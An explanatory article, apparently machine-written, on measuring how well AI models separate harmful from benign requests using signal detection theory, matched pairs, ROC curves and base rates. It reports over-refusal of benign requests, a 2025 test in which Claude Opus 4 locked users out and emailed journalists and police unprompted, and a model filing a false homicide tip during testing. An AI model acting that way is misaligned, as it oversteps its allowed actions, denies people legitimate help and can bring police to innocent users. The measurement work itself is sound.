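# Measuring wrongdoing discrimination with minimal pairs and signal-detection metrics

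## Why a refusal rate does not show whether a model recognises wrongdoing

Wrongdoing discrimination is how well an AI model's responses separate harmful cases from benign ones that resemble them. This mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help committing fraud or planning an attack. They also use models as monitors that scan conversations for misuse, and as agents that send email or operate software with little supervision. A model may therefore refuse a request, flag a document, or report a person to an authority.

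A common safety test measures how many requests a model refuses from a list of harmful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give two explanations for a rise in this refusal rate. The model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may only have become more willing to refuse requests of both kinds. The refusal rate cannot distinguish these explanations because the list contains no safe requests.

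### Four outcomes

For example, a bookkeeper at a small charity might ask a model for help with the accounts. In the harmful version of the request, she has taken £30,000 and wants to rearrange the ledger so that the auditor does not find the gap. In the benign version, she has taken nothing, but the ledger does not balance and she wants to reconcile the same entries before the audit. Both requests mention a shortfall, a run of transfers and an audit, but only the first is a request to hide a theft.

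| | The model refuses | The model helps |
|---|---|---|
| She is hiding embezzlement | Hit | Miss |
| She is reconciling the accounts | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The name "correct rejection" confuses newcomers because in that cell the model helps the bookkeeper. The model rejects the hypothesis that she is doing something wrong, not her request. The same four names apply when the response is a flag or a report. When the response is a refusal, a false alarm is also called a false refusal or an over-refusal.

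Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the model refuses, flags or reports. The false-alarm rate, which machine-learning researchers call the false-positive rate, is the share of benign cases that get the same treatment. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. A test with only harmful cases can measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate.

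Replies do not always fit neatly into the cells. A model might ask the bookkeeper what the transfers were for, or explain reconciliation in general terms and leave the ledger alone. Gupta and Tanwisuth count only refusals as positive responses, so they score a clarifying question to the embezzler as a miss even though it gives her no help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test built from biological research prompts, found that nine of 18 leading models hedged and then partly helped on the riskiest prompts. A yes-or-no score cannot record that kind of response.

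Both rates also describe only behaviour. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that their analysis does not directly measure a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. A model could in principle recognise the theft and still help with the ledger.

### What a harmful-only test rewards

Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones, while model B refuses 80% of harmful requests and 15% of benign ones. On a test with only harmful requests, A scores 95 and B scores 80, so a buyer who saw only those scores would choose A. The buyer would then find that A also refuses two in every five benign requests.

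A model that refuses every prompt scores 100% on refusal rate, but so would a program that returned the same apology to every message without understanding any of them. The evaluation group TAIRC argues in *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026) that if evaluators publish only the share of harmful prompts refused, the easiest way to improve the number is to refuse more widely.

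*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a paper on how harmless further training can damage a model's safety behaviour, includes a control experiment in which the researchers trained models on refusals. They concede that a model which refuses indiscriminately satisfies every safety metric they report, so they leave part of the control unresolved. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a model refused 99% of harmful requests and 99% of benign ones in one disguised format.

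A perfect score may not come from the model. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because a moderation filter blocked every prompt before the model processed it. These scores are useful for assessing the product, since a blocked prompt does no harm, but they are not evidence about either model's judgment. They also don't show how many innocent prompts the same filter would block.

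A model can also seem cautious because it is incompetent. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that operate software tools in five languages, and a model may fail to carry out a harmful instruction because it did not understand the language or could not work the tool. The researchers therefore also gave each model a legitimate task with the same tools. In their main check, the models completed the legitimate task in 2,323 of 2,750 pairs of harmful and legitimate tasks. In the other 427 pairs, the absence of a harmful action cannot count as a decision to hold back. In the 2,323 pairs where the model had shown that it could do the work, it took the harmful action 11.24% of the time, though the uncertainty is wide (roughly 5% to 18.5%).

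Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models identical prompts, and the refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers sorted the prompts by the official risk class of the protein or organism involved, so a hit here means refusing a dangerous topic. Nobody in the prompts is doing anything wrong. xAI's Grok 4.20 separated the riskiest prompts from the benign ones best, with a harm gap (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) of 0.787. It ranked seventh by overall refusal rate, so a reader who treated that rate as a safety ranking would have put six models that discriminated less well above it.

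Some developers now publish results for both harmful and benign requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that accompanies the model's release, gives the two sets of results under separate headings.

### Accuracy depends on the mix of cases

The natural repair is to add benign requests to the test and count the share of all requests that the model handles correctly, which is its accuracy. Write H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of requests that are harmful. Then

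accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − FA).

If 10% of the requests are harmful, A scores 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%, and B scores 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 85% = 84.5%. If 90% are harmful, A scores 91.5% and B scores 80.5%. The ranking reverses although neither model has changed. The two models score the same when 62.5% of the requests are harmful.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Model A | Model B | Refuses everything | Refuses nothing |
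|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.5% | 84.5% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 90% | 10% |

The two right-hand columns are more worrying. When harmful requests are scarce, a model that refuses nothing outscores both A and B. When they are plentiful, a model that refuses everything outscores B and comes within two points of A. Neither model can tell an embezzler from an honest bookkeeper. Each scores well when its fixed response suits the test's mix of harmful and harmless requests. The people who build the test choose that mix, and they don't have to match it to the base rate, which is the share of cases in actual use that are harmful.

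An accuracy score also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, which few people would accept on reflection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A refuses 95 of the harmful requests and B refuses 80, so A stops 15 more. But A also refuses 360 benign requests and B refuses 135, a difference of 225. A is therefore the better choice only if letting one harmful request through is more than 15 times as bad as refusing one benign request. That may well be true for help with a weapon, but it probably isn't for help with a ledger. TAIRC likewise accepts that an institution in a high-consequence field may rationally tolerate more false refusals, while a public information service may not. It objects to combining the two errors into a composite score, because a reader who weighs the errors differently cannot recover the separate rates.

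### Refusing, flagging and reporting

So far this section has considered only refusal, the mildest response to a user suspected of wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer sequence of responses. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence. Separately, automated systems scan conversations and flag some for trained staff, who read the flagged material in context and may close the account. The user can appeal that decision. If the staff see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

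Each step has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a good record at one step doesn't guarantee a good record at the next. False alarms also do more harm at each step. A false refusal wastes some of the honest bookkeeper's time and may insult her. A mistaken flag exposes her private conversation to a stranger, and a mistaken report may bring an officer to her door. An image-recognition system at a high school in Baltimore County, for example, mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* (2026), school officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Four students who are now suing say that at least six patrol cars came anyway and that officers handcuffed and searched them.

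Counts of reports have the same defect as refusal rates. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The referrals could cover most of the real threats on the service or a small share of them, and any number of the referrals could involve no real threat.

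Outside a test, it is often hard to tell which cell of the table a case belongs in. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she planned to attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company informed the police. She now faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she had used Claude as a kind of diary. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes an earlier referral in San Francisco, where a user had named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The man later said he had been joking, and as of early September he had not been arrested or charged. Nobody outside can say with confidence whether that report was a hit or a false alarm.

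In those two cases people made the final decision, but an agent with an email account could act without them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* describes 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 in which researchers confronted the model with flagrant wrongdoing by its user, gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative. The model frequently locked the user out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic considered such whistleblowing perhaps appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. For example, an agent working for the charity might see the transfers in the ledger but not the letter in which the trustees approved them.

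A model's report can also reach real authorities. Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) covers a tip that a model filed during automated testing. The incident has little bearing on how well the model weighs evidence.

### Poor judgment and badly placed thresholds

When a system wrongs somebody or lets a dangerous person go, the people responsible need to know whether it is bad at telling the cases apart, or tells them apart reasonably well but acts at the wrong level of suspicion.

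OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge case looks like a threshold problem. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people in that Canadian town in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) disclosed that the company had banned the suspect's account the previous June without telling the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the automated system had detected the account, and that reviewers had read the material and closed the account. They did not find the credible and imminent planning that the company then required for a referral to the police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the same account. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has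 sued the company for failing to notify anyone.

By this account, the system detected the user, and her name would have gone to the police if the threshold had been lower. But a lower threshold also sends the police more harmless people's names, and O'Leary's letter contains no estimate of how many. One terrible miss shows that the threshold was too high for that case, but not where it should be, or whether better judgment could have caught the same user with less harm to everyone else.

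The remedy depends on why the model refuses honest bookkeepers. If model A refuses them because it acts on slight suspicion, its operator can instruct it to require stronger evidence before refusing, though it will then miss some more cases of wrongdoing. If instead the words "shortfall" and "auditor" trigger a refusal whatever the bookkeeper has done, any setting that makes the model help the honest bookkeeper will also make it help the embezzler, and only better training or more information about the case can solve the problem.

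It is hard to tell from their rates whether A and B differ in threshold or in judgment. A catches more wrongdoing and raises more false alarms, which could result from a lower threshold or from worse judgment. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by converting each model's hit and false-alarm rates into a sensitivity, d′, and a criterion, c.

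## Signal detection theory: separating sensitivity from bias

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how people decide whether a faint tone or light is present. Green and Swets set it out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory* (1991) is a widely used handbook. The theory applies wherever someone has to tell two kinds of case apart on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists uses including lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection.

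Factory inspectors tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because they become more reluctant to call an item faulty, rather than less able to see the faults. Similarly, a judge's definition of reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

### Evidence and a threshold

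The theory treats every decision as a comparison between a threshold and a number, the strength of the evidence that a case is harmful. The number rises if the bookkeeper writes that the auditor must not notice a transfer and falls if she attaches the trustees' letter of approval.

Evidence of wrongdoing varies in strength among both benign and harmful requests. An honest bookkeeper in a panic may sound more suspicious than a careful thief. A plot of the evidence from many requests would show two overlapping humps, with the one for harmful requests further to the right. The model refuses every request whose evidence exceeds its threshold. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests above it.

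Lowering the threshold increases both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and raising it reduces both. The only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the two distributions.

In people, some of the variation comes from inside the observer. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone who hears what may be footsteps on a foggy night, when both the fog and the listener's nerves vary. Language models also vary internally, because they usually choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. But the variation among cases would be enough even without this randomness. The theory also doesn't require anyone to find such a number inside the model. It describes the model's responses, and the description may fit well or badly.

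The humps depend on the cases as well as the model, so a sensitivity figure applies only to a model on a particular set of cases. If an evaluator replaced the honest bookkeepers with people asking for soup recipes, the benign hump would move far to the left and almost any model would seem to discriminate very well.

### Deriving d′ and c

An evaluator can usually observe only the two rates, not the humps. To infer the humps from the rates, the standard version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread.

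The function z takes a share of the area under a normal curve and returns the position, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share lies. Half of the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and about 16% lies below the point one standard deviation under the mean, so z(0.16) is about −1. The function Φ does the reverse and turns a position into a share.

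Place the mean of the benign hump at 0 and the mean of the harmful hump at d′, let each have a standard deviation of 1, and put the threshold at t. The share of benign cases above the threshold is then

FA = Φ(−t), so z(FA) = −t.

The share of harmful cases above it is

H = Φ(d′ − t), so z(H) = d′ − t.

Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. A model with a d′ of 0 cannot distinguish harmful cases from benign ones. With a threshold midway between the means, a d′ of 1 gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, a d′ of 2 gives 84% and 16%, and a d′ of 3 gives 93% and 7%. A negative d′ means the model refuses benign cases more often than harmful ones, which can happen by chance in a small test.

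The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to that midpoint, d′/2:

c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

A negative c means the model is biased toward refusing, and a positive c means it is biased against refusing. The convention varies between texts. Landy measures the threshold from the benign mean, so his c is larger by d′/2, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus sign.

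For the two models from the earlier example (A, with rates of 95% and 40%, and B, with 80% and 15%), the formulas give these values:

| | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.645 | −0.253 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Model B | 0.842 | −1.036 | 1.88 | +0.10 |

On these assumptions the two models discriminate equally well. A refuses more embezzlers only because it refuses on weaker evidence, and it refuses more honest bookkeepers for the same reason. If its operator raised A's threshold to match B's, A would refuse about 80% of harmful requests and 15% of benign ones, almost exactly the same as B.

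### Why simpler indices can mislead

The harm gap, by contrast, is 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B, which makes B look clearly better. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, is 0.775 for A and 0.825 for B. This doesn't independently confirm that B is better, because balanced accuracy equals one half plus half the harm gap.

The harm gap is the right measure if a model either recognises a case with certainty or has no information about it and guesses. Suppose it recognises a fraction k of harmful cases and the same fraction of benign ones, and refuses the rest with probability g. Then H = k + (1 − k)g and FA = (1 − k)g, so the harm gap, H − FA, equals k whatever the value of g. If the evidence instead varies in strength, the gap depends on the model's threshold for refusing as well as its ability to discriminate.

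Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, writes that "every measure of accuracy implies a theory". He describes two people who take a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, while the other recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. Researchers who report percent correct to avoid relying on a theory are still relying on one, and probably one they would reject if they saw it spelled out.

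The next table shows how much an index can move when only the threshold changes. Every row describes the same imaginary model, with a d′ of 1.9.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harm gap | H/FA | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 97.4% | 52.0% | 0.45 | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| −0.7 | 95.1% | 40.1% | 0.55 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0.66 | 4.8 | 0.90 |
| +1.0 | 48.0% | 2.6% | 0.45 | 19 | 0.85 |
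| +2.0 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 0.15 | 92 | 0.78 |

The harm gap is largest when the threshold is midway between the humps and shrinks as the threshold moves either way. A developer could therefore widen the gap by moving an extreme threshold towards the middle, without improving the model's judgment.

The last column is A′, which psychologists devised to estimate sensitivity from one pair of rates without assuming normal curves. For a model with more hits than false alarms,

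A′ = ½ + (H − FA)(1 + H − FA) / [4H(1 − FA)].

A′ usually runs from 0.5, for no discrimination, to 1. In the table, it drops from 0.90 to 0.78 although the model's sensitivity is constant. It therefore replaces the assumption of normal curves with a different assumption, even though people often call it "nonparametric" and treat it as the cautious choice. A′ is 0.87 for model A and 0.89 for model B, again slightly higher for B.

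The ratio of hits to false alarms is the most flawed of these measures, and it has influenced police work. An eyewitness may see the photographs in a line-up all at once or one at a time. Researchers long compared the two procedures by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) pooled 72 tests with 13,143 participants and found a ratio of 7.72 when photographs were shown one at a time and 5.78 when they were shown together. By 2013 about a third of American police precincts were using the one-at-a-time procedure.

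But witnesses who see one photograph at a time are also less willing to pick anyone, and caution alone raises the ratio. Wixted and Mickes (2012), in *The Field of Eyewitness Memory Should Abandon Probative Value*, argued that researchers should compare whole ROC curves instead, as radiologists do. Large studies that did so, with 5,411 participants in total, found no advantage for showing photographs one at a time and some evidence that it was worse.

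Wells and colleagues (2015), in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, object that a witness can pick the suspect, an innocent "filler", or no one. They argue that an analysis with only two responses discards information and does not measure the witness's underlying ability. Wixted and Mickes, in *Evaluating eyewitness identification procedures*, reply that the analysis needs no theory of memory to show which procedure better helps witnesses sort the guilty from the innocent, and that fillers do not invalidate it.

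Both sides make a point that applies to language models. A buyer can use an ROC curve to find out which system sorts requests better without assuming anything about what happens inside the model. But a hedged answer, like a witness's choice of a filler, does not fit a score that allows only two responses.

An unsuitable accuracy measure can mislead researchers for decades. When people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, they accept believable conclusions more readily than unbelievable ones. The difference between their hit and false-alarm rates is also larger for unbelievable conclusions. For about 30 years, psychologists took this to mean that people reason more accurately when they disbelieve the conclusion, and they built theories to explain it. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) collected confidence ratings and found a curved ROC, although the difference score assumes a straight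 one. They concluded that believability had changed only people's willingness to say "valid". The original result had been replicated many times, but replication doesn't help when every study uses the same unsuitable measure. A larger sample only makes the false difference more likely to reach statistical significance.

The same confusion occurs in tests of AI. In *GEOCONTEXT*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five vision-language models whether a street photograph came from within 150 metres of a named place. Ranking the models by accuracy reversed their ranking by d′, because they differed sharply in how readily they answered yes. No model reached a d′ of 1 at the distance a delivery company would need. A refusal benchmark scored by accuracy could show the same reversal, although this task did not involve wrongdoing.

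### The ROC curve and the area under it

A model's hit rate and false-alarm rate at a given threshold are one operating point, which can be plotted with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls from very high to very low while the two distributions stay fixed, the point traces the ROC curve from the bottom left corner, where the model refuses nothing, to the top right, where it refuses everything. If the model cannot discriminate, the curve is the diagonal between those corners. The better it discriminates, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the model would refuse every harmful case and no benign one.

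To draw the curve, an evaluator needs the same model's rates at several thresholds. The evaluator can change the instructions or rewards and test again, or ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. If the model rates each request from 1 ("certainly benign") to 6 ("certainly harmful"), the evaluator can count only a 6 as a flag, then a 5 or 6, and so on down to 2 or higher, which gives five operating points.

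The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises discrimination in one number. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case produces more evidence of harm than a randomly chosen benign one.

For normal humps with equal spread, this gives a formula. Take the evidence from a random harmful case and subtract the evidence from a random benign case. The difference has a mean of d′ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The harmful case wins whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

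AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

Model A's AUC is 0.910 and model B's is 0.908. Given one request from an embezzler and one from an honest bookkeeper, A should correctly identify the embezzler's about 91% of the time.

Psychologists call that kind of question a forced choice, and many prefer it because the answer doesn't depend on a threshold. Wixted considers even percentage correct a fine measure for it. But a forced choice can still be biased. Landy notes that people shown two stimuli in succession often favour one position, so an evaluator should at least vary the order. The task is also artificial, because a deployed model receives one bookkeeper's request at a time and must decide whether to help her. A model that ranks requests well may still refuse far too many of them.

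### When the humps differ in spread

The formula for d′ removes the effect of the threshold only if both distributions have the same spread, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. Harmful requests may range from blatant to barely suspicious while benign ones look much alike, or benign requests may vary more.

Suppose the benign hump has a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful hump has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s. Then z(FA) is still −t, but z(H) = (μ − t)/s, which gives

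z(H) = μ/s + (1/s) × z(FA).

If an evaluator plots z(H) against z(FA) for several thresholds, the points fall on a straight line, known as the z-ROC. Its slope is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one. A slope of 1 means equal spread, and a slope below 1 means that the harmful cases vary more. The area under the ROC curve becomes

AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²)),

which reduces to the earlier formula when the slope is 1.

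Stanislaw and Todorov give a worked example with invented ratings from one observer on 50 signal trials and 25 noise trials. The same ratings give a d′ of 1.86, 1.56, 0.96, 0.84 or 1.70, depending on which rating counts as a yes. The fitted slope is 1.28, so the noise varies more than the signal, and the area under the fitted curve is 0.82. A′ is little more stable than d′ here, ranging from 0.72 to 0.88.

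Models A and B are therefore equally good if the spreads are equal, but probably not otherwise, and two pairs of rates are not enough to test whether the spreads are equal. If the true slope for both models were two thirds, A would be the better judge, with an AUC of 0.93 to B's 0.90. If the slope were one and a half, B would be better, with an AUC of 0.91 to A's 0.87.

An error in the assumed slope hardly matters when two models have similar thresholds, because it affects both alike. It matters a great deal when one model refuses readily and the other rarely does, which is when evaluators most want to use d′. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against using d′ without evidence, preferably from ratings, that its assumptions hold. For a language model, that means measuring the slope instead of assuming it.

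### Where the threshold ought to be

The best threshold depends on how common harmful cases are and how bad each kind of error is, so a c of 0 is not necessarily desirable.

Suppose a share p of requests is harmful. Let a miss cost C_miss more than a hit, and let a false alarm cost C_FA more than a correct rejection. For a request with evidence x, refusing is the better choice when

P(harmful | x) × C_miss > P(benign | x) × C_FA.

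Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the harmful hump at x divided by the height of the benign one. The model should refuse when the ratio exceeds

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FA/C_miss].

For normal humps with equal spread, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance of x from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore

c* = ln β* / d′.

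If 1% of requests are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, β* is 99. For a model with a d′ of 1.9, c* is then 4.6/1.9, or about 2.4. At that threshold, among 10,000 requests, the model would refuse about 7 of the 100 harmful ones and 4 of the 9,900 benign ones. Even a fairly good detector should therefore refuse very few requests under these conditions, and its 97 errors are only slightly fewer than the 100 it would make by refusing nothing.

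If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the rarity of harmful requests, so β* is 1 and c* is 0. The model now refuses 83 of the 100 harmful requests, but also about 1,690 of the benign ones, so about 95% of its refusals are of benign requests. This policy is correct given that weighting, but anyone who adopts it should state the weighting openly.

A weaker detector should use a more extreme threshold. With a d′ of 1, a 1% base rate, and misses and false alarms equally bad, c* rises to 4.6, because such weak evidence can rarely outweigh the rarity of wrongdoing. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face conflicting pressures on their threshold. It should be high because bombs are very rare, but low because missing one would be terrible.

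The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be best. If 10% of requests are harmful, A's threshold is best when a miss is about 34 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is best when a miss is about 7.5 times as bad. The break-even point of 15 in the earlier comparison lies between these ratios. A developer who thinks neither ratio is reasonable should move the threshold, and does not need to retrain the model to judge better.

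People adjust their thresholds in the right direction when base rates or rewards change, but Landy reports that they typically don't go far enough.

### Police officers and false confessions

A study of police investigators gives a human precedent for measuring sensitivity and bias separately. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, recorded prison inmates confessing to the crimes they were imprisoned for and to crimes they had not committed. They then played ten confessions, five true and five false, to 61 students and 57 police investigators, who judged whether each man was guilty. Believing a true confession counts as a hit, and believing a false one counts as a false alarm.

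| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | A′ | Mean confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62.9% | 46.1% | 0.62 | 6.21 |
| Investigators | 63.8% | 67.1% | 0.48 | 7.35 |

The investigators believed far more of the false confessions than the students did, and they were more confident. A test that contained only guilty men would have shown no difference between the groups. The group averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 for the students and slightly below zero for the investigators, so the investigators were worse at telling true confessions from false ones. They were also more inclined to see guilt, with a c of −0.40 compared with −0.12 for the students.

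Among the investigators, those with special training in interrogation and detecting deception made more false alarms (a correlation of 0.27) and leaned further towards guilt. They also discriminated slightly less well, but this result was not statistically significant. Investigators with longer experience leaned further towards guilt and discriminated less well. The officers were not randomly assigned to training, so these correlations don't prove that the training caused the bias. Kassin and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Meissner and Kassin (2002) that used taped denials instead of confessions. There too, experienced detectives were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more prone to false positives.

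To test whether the investigators did badly only because they expected nearly all confessions to be true, as most in their work probably are, Kassin and colleagues ran the test again. They used video and new participants, and told everyone that half the confessions were false. The new investigators accepted 51.5% of the confessions, down from 65% in the original experiment and about the same as the students, so the bias had gone. But their accuracy was 48.5%, no better than chance. Telling investigators the base rate shifted their threshold for accepting a confession, but gave them no new evidence for telling true confessions from false ones.

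If an operator adds "most users are honest" to a model's instructions, the model may refuse fewer people without getting any better at recognising the honest ones.

### Perfect scores and small tests

The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so d′ is undefined for a model that refuses every harmful request and only some of the benign ones. Wixted suspects that researchers use the difference between the rates instead more because of this problem than because of any argument for it. He thinks that extreme rates usually mean the test was too easy or too short, and that it is better to fix the test than to change the measure.

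Some extreme rates will still remain, and the usual remedy is the log-linear correction. The evaluator adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, adds 1 each to the number of harmful cases and the number of benign cases, and then computes the rates. Its advocates apply it to every result, extreme or not, so that all models are treated the same. It makes little difference on ordinary data. In Landy's example of 47 hits and 21 false alarms, each out of 60, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

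The correction limits how high d′ can go on a small test. Suppose a model is tested once on each of 8 harmful and 20 benign cases and gets them all right. Its corrected hit rate is 8.5/9, or 94.4%, and its corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/21, or 2.4%. These give a d′ of about 3.57, the highest possible on that test. With 100 cases of each kind, the maximum is 5.16. Two models with perfect scores will therefore get different values of d′ if their tests differ in length, and this difference is not evidence that one model is more sensitive than the other.

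The ceiling is also a poor estimate of the model's ability. At the 95% confidence level, eight hits out of eight are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 63%, and zero false alarms in 20 cases are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%. A model at both limits would have a d′ of only 1.3. A single miss on the same test would lower the corrected d′ from 3.57 to 2.95.

For larger tests with rates away from the extremes, a standard approximation gives the uncertainty. If there are n₁ harmful and n₀ benign cases, and φ is the height of the normal curve, the squared standard error of d′ is roughly

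H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA) / [n₀ φ(z(FA))²].

With 100 cases of each kind, A's d′ is 1.90 ± 0.48 and B's is 1.88 ± 0.41. With 1,000 of each, the margins shrink to 0.15 and 0.13. A benchmark with 100 cases of each kind can distinguish a good model from a poor one, but it cannot rank models whose d′ differs by a few tenths.

Even these margins assume that the cases are independent, and often they are not. Twenty versions of the bookkeeper's request with different names and sums are closer to one case than to twenty, and running the same prompt ten times doesn't produce ten cases. Zhang and Wang collected many correlated responses about each site, so they treated the site as the unit in their statistical tests. The resulting standard errors were 0.9 to 1.8 times as large as those calculated without the grouping. For matched pairs, the equivalent is to resample whole pairs with replacement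 many times, recomputing d′ each time. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) supplies code for such bootstrap intervals and recommends multilevel models, which can estimate the variation between groups directly.

Pooling topics can also understate a model's sensitivity if its threshold differs between them. Suppose a model has A's hit and false-alarm rates on questions about weapons and B's on questions about bookkeeping, with equal numbers of each. Its d′ is about 1.9 on both topics, but the pooled rates are 87.5% and 27.5%, which give a d′ of 1.75. The pooled d′ is lower only because the thresholds differ. An evaluator who suspects this should compute d′ for each topic before averaging.

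## How matched harmful and benign cases are built and scored

A model's d′ depends on which benign cases the evaluator compares with the harmful ones. Obviously harmless cases, such as soup recipes, make the task too easy. Evaluators therefore build matched pairs, in which a harmful and a benign case are as similar as possible except for the fact that makes one of them harmful. The benign case is called the benign twin of the harmful one. If the two differ by the smallest possible edit, they form a minimal pair, a term linguists use for two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat".

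### From film reviews to refusal tests

Researchers began using matched pairs in machine learning because classifiers were getting right answers by relying on irrelevant cues. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. Each edited review had to fit its new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. A simple classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews correctly labelled 80% of other original reviews but only 51% of the edited ones, about the same as guessing. It had learned to associate words like "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones, and the workers had left such words unchanged.

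In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues turned this kind of editing into a general testing method. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. Across ten language tasks, leading models scored up to 26 points lower on the altered items than on the originals. People tested on four of those tasks scored at most seven points lower, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the models' drop.

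*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to software that detects hate speech. Eighteen of its 29 tests contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Two of the tests use negation. Google Jigsaw's Perspective flagged 96.4% of the hateful negated statements, such as the claim that some group's lives do not matter, and 96.2% of the harmless ones, such as the statement that nobody in the group deserves to die. A rival product, SiftNinja, flagged 2.9% of the hateful statements and 3.8% of the harmless ones. Both systems had a d′ of about zero on these tests because each flagged hateful and harmless statements at nearly the same rate.

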